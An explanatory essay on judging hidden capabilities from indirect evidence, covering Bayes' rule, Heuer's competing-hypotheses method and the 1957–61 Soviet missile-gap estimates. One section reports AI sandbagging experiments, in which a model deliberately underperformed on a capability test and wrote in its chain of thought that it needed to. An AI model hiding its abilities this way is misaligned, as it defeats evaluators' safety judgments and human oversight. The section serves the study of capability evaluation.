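# Estimating concealed capabilities from indirect evidence, from Soviet missiles to AI models

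## How evidence should change an estimate of something hidden

An intelligence estimate is a written judgment, under uncertainty, of what a target has, can do or will do. The target is usually a foreign state, and the hardest estimates concern weapons that the state has reason to hide. Analysts rarely see these weapons directly, so they work from indirect evidence. These are observations that bear on a capability without showing it, such as an oddly proportioned building, a shipment of metal tubes or a base where radio traffic has stopped. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities face a similar problem, because a model can fail a test that it is able to pass.

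Most estimates never get a proper check. In the late 1950s, the CIA office that drafted intelligence estimates spent almost three years trying to score more than a hundred of them against later events. Kent (1975), who directed the office, recalled that too often an old estimate could be compared only with a newer one. A few famous cases can be checked because inspectors, archives or defectors eventually showed what was really there. They include the supposed missile gap between the Soviet Union and the United States, the Soviet missiles in Cuba, the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk and the weapons programmes that American agencies attributed to Iraq in 2002. In AI research, an experimenter can build a model with a hidden ability and so know the truth from the start.

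### How US agencies agree on an estimate

The most formal American intelligence product is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). A Special NIE (SNIE) answers one urgent question. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes how an NIE is produced. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, first circulates terms of reference that define the question and assign the drafting. One or more analysts write a draft, senior officials from all the agencies review it, and the agency heads and the Director consider the result before it goes to the President. According to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, agency representatives go over the full text line by line and attach a confidence level to each key judgment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* notes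 that the CIA's clandestine service also vets the sources to remove doubtful ones.

In Kent's day an ordinary estimate took six to eight weeks, and the large ones on Soviet forces often took six to eight months. But during the Suez crisis of November 1956, one of his colleagues drafted an estimate of Soviet intentions in about half an hour, and the agency chiefs cleared it around midnight.

An agency that cannot accept a judgment may record a dissent, usually in a footnote. The agency chiefs could not outvote the Director of Central Intelligence, who then headed the intelligence system, because the estimate was legally his. In 1956 every colleague disagreed with the director, Allen Dulles, about how Arab states would react to American arms for Israel. He printed their view in one paragraph and his own in the next.

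Two customs that Kent described affect how much a reader can learn from a dissent. Chairmen tried to settle minor disagreements at the drafting table, so a page without footnotes did not prove that everyone agreed. Although a dissenter could write almost anything in a footnote, custom discouraged any reminder that an earlier dissent had turned out right. A reader therefore saw the objection without the dissenter's record, the most useful guide to how seriously to take it. The Congressional Research Service quotes a similar, later complaint from John McLaughlin, a former deputy director, that negotiation waters down judgments.

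### Probability and confidence

The current US rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued as *Analytic Standards* (2015) and has since amended. The directive sets seven probability bands and two interchangeable sets of words for them.

| Probability | Terms | Alternative terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
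| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The scale has no word for 0% or 100%, and it covers only the likelihood of an event or development. Analysts separately state their confidence in the basis for that judgment, including the quantity and quality of their sources and their understanding of the topic. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

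Two estimates can give the same probability with different levels of confidence. Someone who has examined a fair coin can put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a sealed building may also put the chance that it holds centrifuges at 50%, but with low confidence. One good photograph could change the analyst's estimate a lot, while the estimate for the coin would stay at 50%.

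The National Intelligence University counts the 2002 estimate on Iraq among those that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required the agencies to check how their products express uncertainty, and the first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007. But a practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments reported in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of them used the directive's framework. The practitioner called the scale restrictive and cumbersome, and said that analysts write "likely" and "unlikely" without thinking of the percentages it assigns to those words.

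ODNI also requires analysts to explain any change from an earlier judgment and to say whether new information or different reasoning led to it. To do that well, an analyst needs some idea of how much a piece of information should change an estimate.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule supplies the arithmetic. Its handiest form uses odds. The odds on a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% corresponds to odds of 1 to 1 and 80% to odds of 4 to 1. Updating then takes one multiplication:

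revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, the CIA analyst Zlotnick wrote the rule for updating an estimate as R = PL, where the revised odds (R) equal the prior odds (P) times the likelihood ratio (L). He gave a military example in which a foreign army moves troops to a border. If an analyst thinks the move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 2. An analyst who started with even odds on war would now put them at 2 to 1, or 67%. One who started at 10% would reach only 18% with the same evidence and ratio. *Theorem for Prediction*, another article from the CIA's files, mentions the ratio's other common name, the Bayes factor.

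Zlotnick took part in CIA research that applied the rule. Analysts estimated the prior odds once, at the start, then judged only the likelihood ratio of each new item, and a computer updated the odds. This division of work fit some psychologists' findings, which suggested that people judge single items of evidence better than they combine many. Critics objected that analysts would never agree on the numbers. Zlotnick recorded the reply that analysts disagree just as much when they use words, but the wording hides their disagreement.

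Zlotnick acknowledged the method's limits. Evidence can become outdated, since a government that has no missiles in January may have decided to build some by February. Some evidence also influences the target's behavior instead of reflecting it. When President Kennedy warned Moscow in 1962 against putting missiles in Cuba, an analyst applying the method mechanically would have raised the odds of a shipment, because such warnings are more likely when one is coming. Kennedy hoped the warning would lower those odds. For such cases, Zlotnick advised analysts to imagine that the odds were even before the event and estimate directly what they should be after it.

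### What a missing sign is worth

A search that finds nothing is still evidence, and an analyst can use the rule to calculate how much it should change the estimate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a country has a secret missile base somewhere in a region. Aircraft photograph 30% of the region, and the photo-interpreters recognise 90% of the bases that appear in their pictures. If the base exists and is equally likely to be anywhere in the region, the detection probability (the chance that the search would have found it) is 0.30 × 0.90, or 27%. The chance of finding nothing is therefore 73% if the base exists and, ignoring false alarms, 100% if it does not. The likelihood ratio of the empty search is 0.73, so the estimate falls from 50% to about 42%.

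Covering 95% of the region raises the detection probability to 85.5%. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.145, which lowers the estimate to about 13%.

If the country tries to hide the base and has an even chance of success, the detection probability halves to about 43%, and the thorough search lowers the estimate only to about 36%.

| Search that finds nothing | Detection probability | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 50% |
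|---|---|---|---|
| 30% covered, no hiding | 27% | 0.73 | 42% |
| 95% covered, no hiding | 85.5% | 0.145 | 13% |
| 95% covered, even chance of successful hiding | 43% | 0.57 | 36% |
| Perfect search, even chance of successful hiding | 50% | 0.50 | 33% |

In the last row, half of all such bases would escape any search of this kind, so no number of these searches can bring the estimate below 33%. More flights would be wasted, but a different kind of search that could find those hidden bases would still be useful.

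The 36% combines the chances of a well-hidden base and a poorly hidden one. Before the search, each was 25%. After it, the chance of a poorly hidden base has fallen to about 5%, while the chance of a well-hidden one has risen to about 32%. An analyst who suspects skilful concealment can therefore fairly say that the empty photographs strengthen that suspicion, and a colleague can fairly say that they make a base less likely overall. The first analyst would be wrong, however, to treat the higher chance of a well-hidden base as a higher chance of any base.

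All of these results depend on the even chance of hiding, which is a judgment. If the analyst had put it at 90%, the same thorough search would have lowered the estimate only from 50% to about 48%. If the country had known in advance which 30% of the region the aircraft would cover, the first search would have provided almost no evidence, because the base would have been somewhere else. An analyst who invokes concealment should therefore say how likely it is to succeed, against which kind of search, and on what grounds.

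The likelihood ratio of silence, meaning that no sign is seen, is (1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*), where *d* is the chance of seeing the sign if the capability exists and *f* is the chance of seeing it if the capability does not. Silence is evidence against the capability as long as *d* is larger than *f*. Concealment lowers *d* and brings the ratio closer to 1, where silence is not evidence either way, so it weakens the evidence without reversing it.

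Silence supports the capability only when *d* is smaller than *f*, meaning that the sign is less likely with the capability than without it. Suppose an ordinary base sends routine radio traffic in 60% of weeks, and a base with a secret weapon restricts its traffic to 20% of weeks. The probability of a silent week is then 80% at the secret base and 40% at the ordinary one. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a silent week raises a 50% estimate to 67%. But the analyst needs a reason to think that an ordinary base would have sent more traffic, and must then count routine traffic as evidence *against* the secret weapon. A sign and its absence cannot both support the same hypothesis. If *d* is larger than *f*, then 1 − *d* is smaller than 1 − *f*, however cunning the opponent is.

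Intelligence officers call hiding true signs denial and planting false ones deception. Denial weakens the evidence from missing signs, as described above, while deception weakens the evidence from signs that do appear. Suppose a sign appears in 80% of cases with the capability and 10% of cases without it. Its likelihood ratio is 8, which raises a 50% estimate to 89%. If a country without the capability would fake the sign half the time, the 10% rises to 55%, the ratio falls to about 1.5, and the same sign raises a 50% estimate only to 59%. A bluffing country wants to look stronger than it is, so the direction in which a country wants to mislead matters as much as its skill at doing so. The essay *From Unreliable Sources*, which applies Bayesian reasoning to human informants, describes one method of deception, in which an adversary sends true but trivial reports through a source until analysts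 trust it, then slips in one damaging falsehood.

### Signs that share an assumption

An analyst can multiply the likelihood ratios of several signs only if the signs are independent given each hypothesis. This means that once one assumes the hypothesis true (or false), seeing one sign does not change the chance of seeing the others. Three such signs with a likelihood ratio of 2.5 each have a combined ratio of 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5, about 16, which raises a probability of 50% to 94%.

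That fails when several signs depend on the same assumption. For example, analysts studying photographs of a plant notice a heavy power line, a guarded rail spur and a tall ventilation stack. They take all three as signs of a weapons plant because they assume that civilian plants in that country rarely have such features. In this example, the assumption has an 80% chance of being right. If it is right, each feature appears at 80% of weapons plants and 20% of civilian ones. If it is wrong, civilian plants have each feature as often as weapons plants do.

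One feature alone has a likelihood ratio of 2.5. The three together have a ratio of 4.7, which moves even odds to 82%, whereas the naive sum gave a ratio of 16 and an estimate of 94%. Further features of the same kind add almost nothing. Even a thousand could not raise the ratio above 5, because there is a one-in-five chance that the assumption is false and all of them are worthless. A survey of civilian plants in the region would help far more. If it confirmed the assumption, the three features would have a combined ratio of 64 and the estimate would rise to 98%.

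Independent reports that agree can be strong evidence even when each is unreliable. *From Unreliable Sources* gives the example of a source who cannot recall a seven-digit code and guesses. That guess is useless alone, but if a second person with no link to the first gives the same seven digits, the chance of a coincidence is one in ten million, so the two guesses together are good evidence. The analyst still has to rule out a common origin, such as both people giving the number of a familiar taxi firm. Adversaries also exploit analysts' trust in agreement by planting several matching false reports.

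The shared assumption can be the analyst's own opinion. Zlotnick pointed out that analysts judge a report's accuracy partly by whether it fits what they already believe, so a true report of something improbable gets a low reliability grade and doesn't change their estimate as it should. He also described how warnings become less informative during a crisis. After weeks of threats and military alerts, the only peaceful explanation left is that a large state means to bully its small neighbour without invading. Troop movements fit that explanation almost as well as they fit invasion, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the evidence that looks decisive in hindsight barely changed anyone's estimate at the time.

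Agreement among agencies raises the same difficulty. A 2004 review by senior intelligence officials, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, found that the analysts who draft a National Intelligence Estimate are usually the ones whose earlier work it draws on, and that little independent knowledge is added. When several agencies endorse the same reading of the same reports, their agreement does not amount to several pieces of evidence. Likewise, a dissent deserves more attention when the dissenters have information or technical knowledge that the majority lacks than when they have only weighed the shared evidence differently.

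### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Few analysts multiply likelihood ratios in daily work. The best-known substitute is in Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. Heuer thought most analysts choose the answer they suspect is right and then look for evidence that fits it. They find plenty, but fail to notice that it fits other answers too. His remedy, in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, has eight steps.

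The analyst begins by listing every hypothesis worth considering, preferably with colleagues of different backgrounds. At this stage Heuer separates a disproved hypothesis, against which there is positive evidence, from one that merely lacks support. Deception usually belongs with the latter. A well-run deception leaves little evidence of itself, so the analyst should keep the possibility on the list until something disproves it or a systematic search has come up empty. (The procedure cannot rescue an analyst whose list omits the true explanation, as happened with a Soviet test site in the 1970s.)

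The second step is to list the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. Heuer includes assumptions and missing evidence in this list. For each hypothesis, the analyst asks what should be visible if it were true. If something expected is missing, the analyst asks whether it did not happen, is hard to observe, is hidden, or went unnoticed because nobody looked. These questions serve the same purpose as a detection probability, but without numbers.

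The next step, which Heuer considers the most important, is to draw a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. The analyst takes one item of evidence at a time and marks it as consistent, inconsistent or irrelevant for each hypothesis, to find out which items are diagnostic, meaning that they help to tell the hypotheses apart. A high temperature, for example, is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness it is. Heuer illustrates the matrix with invented evidence about whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement on the matter is useless because he might say one thing and do another, so it fits every hypothesis. An increase in radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents abroad is diagnostic because it is more likely if retaliation is coming. Heuer also allows the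 analyst to replace each mark with the probability of seeing that item if the hypothesis were true. Dividing one probability by another in the same row gives the likelihood ratio for those two hypotheses.

In the fourth step the analyst rewords, adds or merges hypotheses and removes evidence that has no diagnostic value. In the fifth, the analyst works down the columns to rank the hypotheses, trying to refute each one and tentatively favouring the one with the fewest marks against it. This runs against instinct. Marks in favour count for little, because anyone can compile a long list of facts that fit a reasonable hypothesis. In the sixth step the analyst returns to the few items that decided the ranking and asks what would follow if they were wrong. Heuer would also have the analyst consider the motive, opportunity, means and cost of deception as a deception planner in the other country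 would see them. In the last two steps the analyst reports how likely all the hypotheses are, including the rejected ones, and names future observations that would show that events were taking another course.

Heuer warns that the count of minuses gives only a rough ranking, and that the analyst, not the matrix, must decide. Three minuses that rest on the same doubtful premise look like three refutations but may amount to one. In his closing chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer also says that conclusions may come from the assumptions used to read the evidence rather than from the evidence itself. The count also leaves out how plausible each hypothesis was at the outset, which Bayes' rule takes into account.

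The chapter calls the procedure proven, a claim that experimenters later examined. *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, an article on the CIA's website, raises a more basic objection. It argues that Heuer misunderstood the analyst's job by treating it as a branch of psychology, because knowing how minds go wrong does not tell an analyst how to produce knowledge. That seems a fair criticism of the book's emphasis, but less so of the matrix. Analysts use the matrix mainly to judge how well each item of evidence fits each explanation, which would be worth doing even if they were free of bias.

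### Hidden abilities in AI models

A language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. With further training, it can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Its developers do not program these abilities individually, so they have to test the finished model to find out what it can do. These tests are called capability evaluations. Developers and government institutes often use them to decide whether a model needs safeguards before release, for example because it could help someone build a weapon.

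A model's score depends on how testers run the test. The model may fail a problem when given only the question but solve it when given worked examples, a calculator or extra training on similar problems. Efforts to bring out a model's best performance are called elicitation. A low score after weak elicitation is limited evidence that the model lacks the capability, just as finding nothing in photographs that cover only 30% of the region is limited evidence that nothing is there.

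AI models can conceal capabilities by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a capability evaluation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper on research into scheming by AI models, describes a demonstration in which experimenters used the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any question) to tell a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model gave wrong answers to questions that it answered correctly under control instructions. This shows that a model can hide knowledge when told to, but not whether one would do so without being told.

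The other demonstration comes closer to that. Experimenters gave a model the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than 50% of its answers right. It did worse than it did without the second message, and in its chain of thought, the working it wrote out before answering, it stated that it needed to underperform. The experimenters had not told it to give wrong answers, but they had supplied both the goal and the reason to fail, and they could read its plan. A tester without such a written plan has only the low score, which might mean that the ability is absent, that the elicitation was poor, or that the model held back. Repeating the same test many times would not separate these explanations, because a model with a reason to hold back on the first run would have the same reason on every other run.

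## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched Sputnik I and II, the first artificial satellites, that autumn. Many Americans came to believe the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, and politicians called the difference the missile gap. The worst fear was a surprise attack that would destroy the bases of the Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, before the bombers could take off.

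The Soviet Union had four operational ICBM launchers in mid-1961 and 91 two years later. *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, took both figures from American analysis of the Soviet programme through the 1960s. The Soviets did not supply the count, but it was made after satellites had begun photographing the launch sites regularly.

Five estimates issued between December 1957 and September 1961 forecast these numbers. The figures in the table are for launchers, except in the first row, where they are for missiles.

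| Estimate | Agency | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIE 11-10-57 (December 1957) | Main text | 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1961 | – |
| NIE 11-8-59 (February 1960) | Main text | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| NIE 11-8-60 (August 1960) | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| | State, Joint Staff | high side of 150–200 | 400–700 |
| | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| | Army, Navy | 50 | 200 |
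| NIE 11-8-61 (June 1961) | Main text | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| | State | 75–125 | 200–450 |
| | Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| | Army, Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
| NIE 11-8/1-61 (September 1961) | Main text | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| | Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| **Later count** | | **4** | **91** |

### Secrecy and boasting

Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* lists effective Soviet secrecy and deceptive Soviet announcements among the causes of the false gap. Foreigners could not travel in most of the country, and Soviet citizens who talked to them risked the attention of the secret police. Meanwhile the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed to have missiles that he did not have. On 5 February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs. Parkinson and Potter record that by June, CIA analysts who had studied his statements accepted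 as fact that mass production had begun.

Khrushchev bluffed about his missiles because the Soviet Union was behind. The historian Timothy Naftali, speaking on the panel recorded in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, drew on Soviet leadership records opened in the previous decade. They show that the government was short of money and worried about collapsing apartment balconies. In late 1959 Khrushchev decided to concentrate military investment on strategic missiles, which would take years to develop, and to cut conventional forces in the meantime. He feared that the Americans would exploit his weakness if they knew of it. Another panellist, John Prados, added that the Soviets had recruited William Whalen, an American officer working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had access to the National Intelligence Estimates, so Khrushchev could learn whether the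 bluff was working.

A boast of this kind should hardly have changed an estimate, because a weak state that wants to deter an attack has as much reason to make it as a strong one. Secrecy is just as ambiguous, because a government may need to hide that it has only four launchers or to hide the locations of two hundred. Combining the boast with secrecy worked because nobody outside the Soviet Union could check the claim.

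### Counting the test flights

SNIE 11-10-57, issued two months after Sputnik I, forecast that the Soviet Union would have its first operational ICBMs some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and 500 of them within about two years after that, according to CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). It described the Soviet programme as having an extremely high priority and possibly already being on a "crash" basis.

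A crash programme should involve frequent test flights, and the United States was well placed to count them. Kent, whose office drafted the estimates, wrote in a briefing note of February 1961 that American monitoring had detected nearly all successful Soviet launches. The Hyland panel, a group of missile experts from industry and the armed services, advised the Director of Central Intelligence. In November 1958 it knew of ten ICBM tests and expected 20 to 30 more by July 1959. When it met again in August 1959, it learned that there had been only 15 more. The panel dropped the idea of a crash programme and called the Soviet pace "deliberate".

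This was a sound use of missing evidence. The chance of detecting a successful launch was close to 100%, so the missing tests had almost certainly not taken place. But a slow test programme is evidence of how urgently a country is working, and much weaker evidence of how many missiles it will eventually build. The panel still thought the Soviets might have as many as 400 to 500 operational missiles by late 1962.

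The next forecast again assumed a deliberate pace of Soviet deployment and again predicted large numbers. NIE 11-8-59, which came out in February 1960 despite its number, was the first to count launchers, since a missile without one is no immediate threat. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960) shows that the drafters had no direct evidence of how the Soviets meant to deploy their ICBMs. They assumed that one large assembly plant was gradually increasing production to 15 missiles a month and that builders were increasing construction to as many as nine launchers a month, which gave 140 launchers by mid-1961. Assuming a second plant raised the figure to 200. The published range of 140 to 200 therefore came from assuming either one plant or two, although it looked like a measurement's margin of error.

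The drafters also estimated how many launchers Soviet planners might want. To be highly confident of crippling the exposed American bases in mid-1961, the planners would have needed 225 launchers if the missile performed as well as analysts thought possible, and 470 if it performed as badly as they thought possible. Both production forecasts fell short of both numbers, but the drafters judged either forecast force large enough to deter the United States and threaten its bombers. The Air Force's intelligence chief thought the Soviets had a larger aim, "decisive military superiority", and forecast 640 launchers by mid-1963.

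### The search for launch sites

In January 1960 hostile senators asked the Director, Allen Dulles, why the forecasts had fallen. In response, he ordered a new review of the evidence. An interagency working group examined every suspected launch site, including a long list that the Air Force had not previously shared. By April, Parkinson and Potter report, the group had sorted about 95 locations. It confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam, and rated no others as probable, four as possible and twelve as undetermined. It judged the rest doubtful or negative.

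Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA branch that studied guided missiles, and his colleague Edward Proctor asked American contractors what it took to deploy ICBMs. From their answers, Inlow estimated that a Soviet force of 500 missiles on the forecast schedule would need numerous factories and hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps as many as 500,000. Gaps in the photography could explain why nobody had seen the launch pads, but hardly why nobody had noticed so many workers and factories. Inlow's argument depended on American methods, however, and the United States had little experience of building missile sites. The argument was also much weaker against a force of a few dozen missiles than against one of several hundred.

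The Air Force answered that American collection was missing the evidence. Day's *Of myths and missiles* explains that the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, could not photograph the whole Soviet Union, so Air Force analysts could assume there were missiles in any territory that remained unexamined. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, which ended the flights. His route would have taken him over Plesetsk and Yur'ya, two of the suspected sites that later proved to be real.

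The Air Force was right that American coverage of Soviet territory had gaps in early 1960. Even in September 1961, after a year of satellite missions, the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) claimed good coverage of only "more than 50 percent" of the areas where deployment was most likely, and coverage in early 1960 had been poorer.

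Incomplete photographic coverage is not by itself a reason to think that the Soviets had hidden a large missile force. Suppose that the search covered half the likely territory and that analysts recognised half of the sites they photographed. If each site had an independent chance of discovery, they would miss any given site 75% of the time, but they would miss all of ten sites only about 6% of the time. A force of 50 to 100 launchers would have needed about 10 to 15 sites. To hide them all, the Soviets would have had to put nearly every one where the Americans were not looking.

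### Thirty-six dissents

The review turned up no new direct evidence, and the agencies' disagreement widened in August 1960. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* reproduces the conclusions of that month's estimate, NIE 11-8-60. The agencies now admitted that their calculations of what Soviet planners would want varied too much with the assumptions to support a forecast. They had no better method, so they described three illustrative programmes, which would produce 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. Dulles found 400 most plausible, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. The State Department and the Joint Staff favoured a figure between 400 and 700. CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the corresponding figures for mid-1961 as 150 for the CIA, 200 for the Air Force and 50 for the Army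 and Navy.

In February, forecasts of the number of Soviet launchers in mid-1963 ranged from 350 to 640. Six months later they ranged from 200 to 700, in an estimate with 36 dissenting footnotes. Parkinson and Potter conclude that the later estimate increased uncertainty instead of reducing it. Policymakers could not use the evidence to choose among the forecasts, because the agencies all had the same evidence and disagreed chiefly about what the Soviet leaders wanted. The range was also still too narrow, since even the lowest forecast was more than twice the number of launchers the Soviets actually had in mid-1963.

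The Army's intelligence chief dissented in a footnote that deserved more attention. He argued that much of the direct evidence consisted of "negative indications", and that his colleagues overestimated the Soviet force because they rejected this evidence as insufficient. He also saw no sign that the Soviets had built more ICBMs than their test programme needed, although the main text dated series production to early 1959, around the time of Khrushchev's speech.

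The CIA history confirms his complaint. The estimators had decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment could not be taken to mean a lack of deployment. They therefore gave no weight to the searches that had found nothing, although these were evidence, if not proof. In his briefing note, Kent called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" and wrote that his office would have preferred to give no numbers at all. It gave them because no other threat to the United States seemed so important.

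In June 1961, CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (NIE 11-8-61, 1961) cut the main forecast for that summer to between 50 and 100 launchers. Analysts could not be sure whether they lacked evidence because poor coverage and good Soviet security had hidden the sites or because the Soviets had built few of them. They had "reasonably good evidence" for between two and four launch complexes, but their forecast implied 10 to 15, largely because they allowed for what they thought they had missed. A CIA annex on method (1961) acknowledged that estimates of missiles relied much more on indirect evidence than estimates of bombers, for which analysts had good production data.

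Three dissents treated the missing evidence differently. The State Department's intelligence chief wanted the estimate to give the largest possible force as well as the most likely one, and he put the maximum at 200. The request was reasonable because defence planners need both numbers, but he also raised the most likely figure to between 75 and 125.

The Air Force estimated at least 120. It said it had identified six areas with reasonably good evidence of deployment and was studying about 20 more. It argued that if some of these turned out to be mistakes, others would undoubtedly replace them. By that reasoning, no number of mistaken identifications could lower the estimate. The Air Force also took Soviet secrecy as a sign of how much the missile programme mattered to Moscow.

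The Army and Navy estimated "a few" launchers and argued that the near absence of evidence strengthened their case, because they had reasons to expect evidence. The Soviet ICBM was about twice the size of the American Atlas, ran on liquid fuel that could not be stored in the missile, and depended on railways, so American intelligence should have noticed the major work needed to build launchers for it. In other Soviet missile programmes, a trial launch site had appeared at the test range no later than the first operational site, but the first signs of a trial site for the ICBM appeared only in 1960.

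### Photographs, an explosion and a spy

Corona, the first American photographic satellite programme, returned its first usable pictures of the Soviet Union in August 1960. The cameras recorded less detail than those of the U-2 but covered far more ground. The next mission, in December, was the first to photograph an ICBM site. Even with pictures, analysts could not confirm any ICBM launchers at Plesetsk, in the north-west, though they could make out large support areas, anti-aircraft missiles and what looked like housing for 5,000 to 15,000 people. A satellite mission finally identified the site in 1962.

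The missions of summer 1961 were more productive, partly because analysts now knew to look for launch pads like the simplified pair that had appeared at Tyuratam. Photographs showed similar pads at Yur'ya, Yoshkar-Ola and Verkhnyaya Salda, with a possible fourth complex near Kostroma. Analysts had not suspected Yoshkar-Ola or Kostroma, which confirmed the Air Force's warning about unknown sites. But the new complexes were still under construction. The photographs also ruled out many suspected areas, leaving four under active study. According to Day, a mission late that year finally proved that the unexamined parts of Siberia were not full of ICBMs.

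Photographs could not show which missile the Soviets meant to put on the pads. Most analysts concluded from the size of the pads, and from the use of roads instead of rails, that the Soviets had designed them for a missile smaller than the existing ICBM. The Air Force thought the Soviets might adapt the pads for that ICBM.

According to the Office of the Historian text, analysts in the same search also identified about 50 fixed sites in the western Soviet Union, with some 200 pads for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not America. They had previously thought that mobile units operated these missiles. American intelligence had therefore failed to recognise the launch sites of a large deployment, as the Air Force said could happen. But it had picked up other traces, including shipments of liquid oxygen and sightings of missiles, and the June estimate based on them had got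 the size of the force about right. Inlow's expectation that a big programme would leave traces therefore held for the medium-range missiles. And because analysts had now shown that they could find dozens of missile sites, their finding only a few ICBM sites was much better evidence that the ICBM force was small.

The second source of new information was an accident. On 25 October 1960 Moscow Radio reported that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash the day before. From that day an unusual number of aircraft flew to Tyuratam from Moscow and Dnepropetrovsk, although the test range then stood idle for three months. In the following months clandestine sources reported an explosion that had killed or injured hundreds of people. Parkinson and Potter describe how analysts slowly worked out that a new type of ICBM had blown up during its first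 attempted launch. Test flights in February and March 1961 confirmed that the missile existed, and American intelligence named it the SS-7. It came from a factory in Dnepropetrovsk, which would explain the flights from that city.

The explosion showed that the Soviets were already working on a replacement for their original missile, the SS-6, and so had a reason to build few SS-6s. It did not show how many older missiles were in service or how soon the new one would be ready. By mid-September 1961, two thirds of that year's 39 launches from Tyuratam had involved new vehicles.

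The third source was Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who had contacted the CIA and the British in August 1960. He first met their officers in April 1961, and a CIA report of 16 May recorded his view that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted the world to believe the Soviet Union had a tremendous ICBM programme, when the programme was practically non-existent. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. Over two years he supplied thousands of pages of military documents, including secret publications of the missile forces.

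Penkovsky could report on Soviet intentions, which photographs could not show, but he could not give a count that anyone could verify. He might also have been mistaken or under Soviet control. There was good reason to doubt that he was a plant, because Moscow was trying to look strong and a false agent supporting that effort would have exaggerated the missile force. The June estimate, which appeared three weeks after his report, still put the force at 50 to 100 launchers. Inlow concluded that the evidence for large-scale production and deployment "really hadn't been much".

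### The first missile was never meant for a large force

In early September 1961 the Hyland panel met again and concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 operational launch pads. On 21 September the agencies issued NIE 11-8/1-61, which estimated 10 to 25 launchers. Its forecast of 75 to 125 for mid-1963 was the only one in the series to include the true figure. The agencies now believed the force was so small because Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few SS-6s and continue work on a successor.

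Earlier forecasts had assumed that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 widely. Parkinson and Potter call this assumption the major flaw of the February 1960 estimate, and note that analysts had inferred it from their strongest evidence, the continued testing of the missile. The tests proved that the SS-6 was powerful and reliable. But the same rocket launched Soviet spacecraft, so continued firings were to be expected whether or not the Soviets wanted hundreds of SS-6s as weapons. In 1959 the Hyland panel considered whether some of the tests were really for the space programme, but it still expected the SS-6 to enter service, partly because it had no evidence of a second-generation ICBM. That absence was weak evidence against one, because a missile still in design makes no flights to monitor. Designers must have started work on the SS-7, a second-generation ICBM, by 1958 to have it ready for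 testing when they did.

A few years earlier, analysts had expected the Soviets to build hundreds of heavy bombers. The Soviets built about 60 of one type and 115 of another, then lost interest. The February 1960 CIA estimate attributed this partly to disappointment with the aircraft and growing confidence in missiles. CIA analysts therefore knew that Moscow had recently developed an expensive long-range weapon, found it inadequate and waited for something better, but they did not treat the SS-6 as a possible repeat. Fred Kaplan, a journalist on the JFK Library panel, noted that the forecast of 500 bombers became a forecast of 500 missiles.

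Without that premise, most of the other arguments were much weaker. The capacity of an assembly plant, the speed at which builders could finish launchers and the number of American bases to destroy had looked like separate lines of evidence, but each could help to forecast the size of the SS-6 force only if the Soviets wanted a large one. More evidence of the same kind could not make up for a false assumption, as in the earlier example of the suspected weapons plant.

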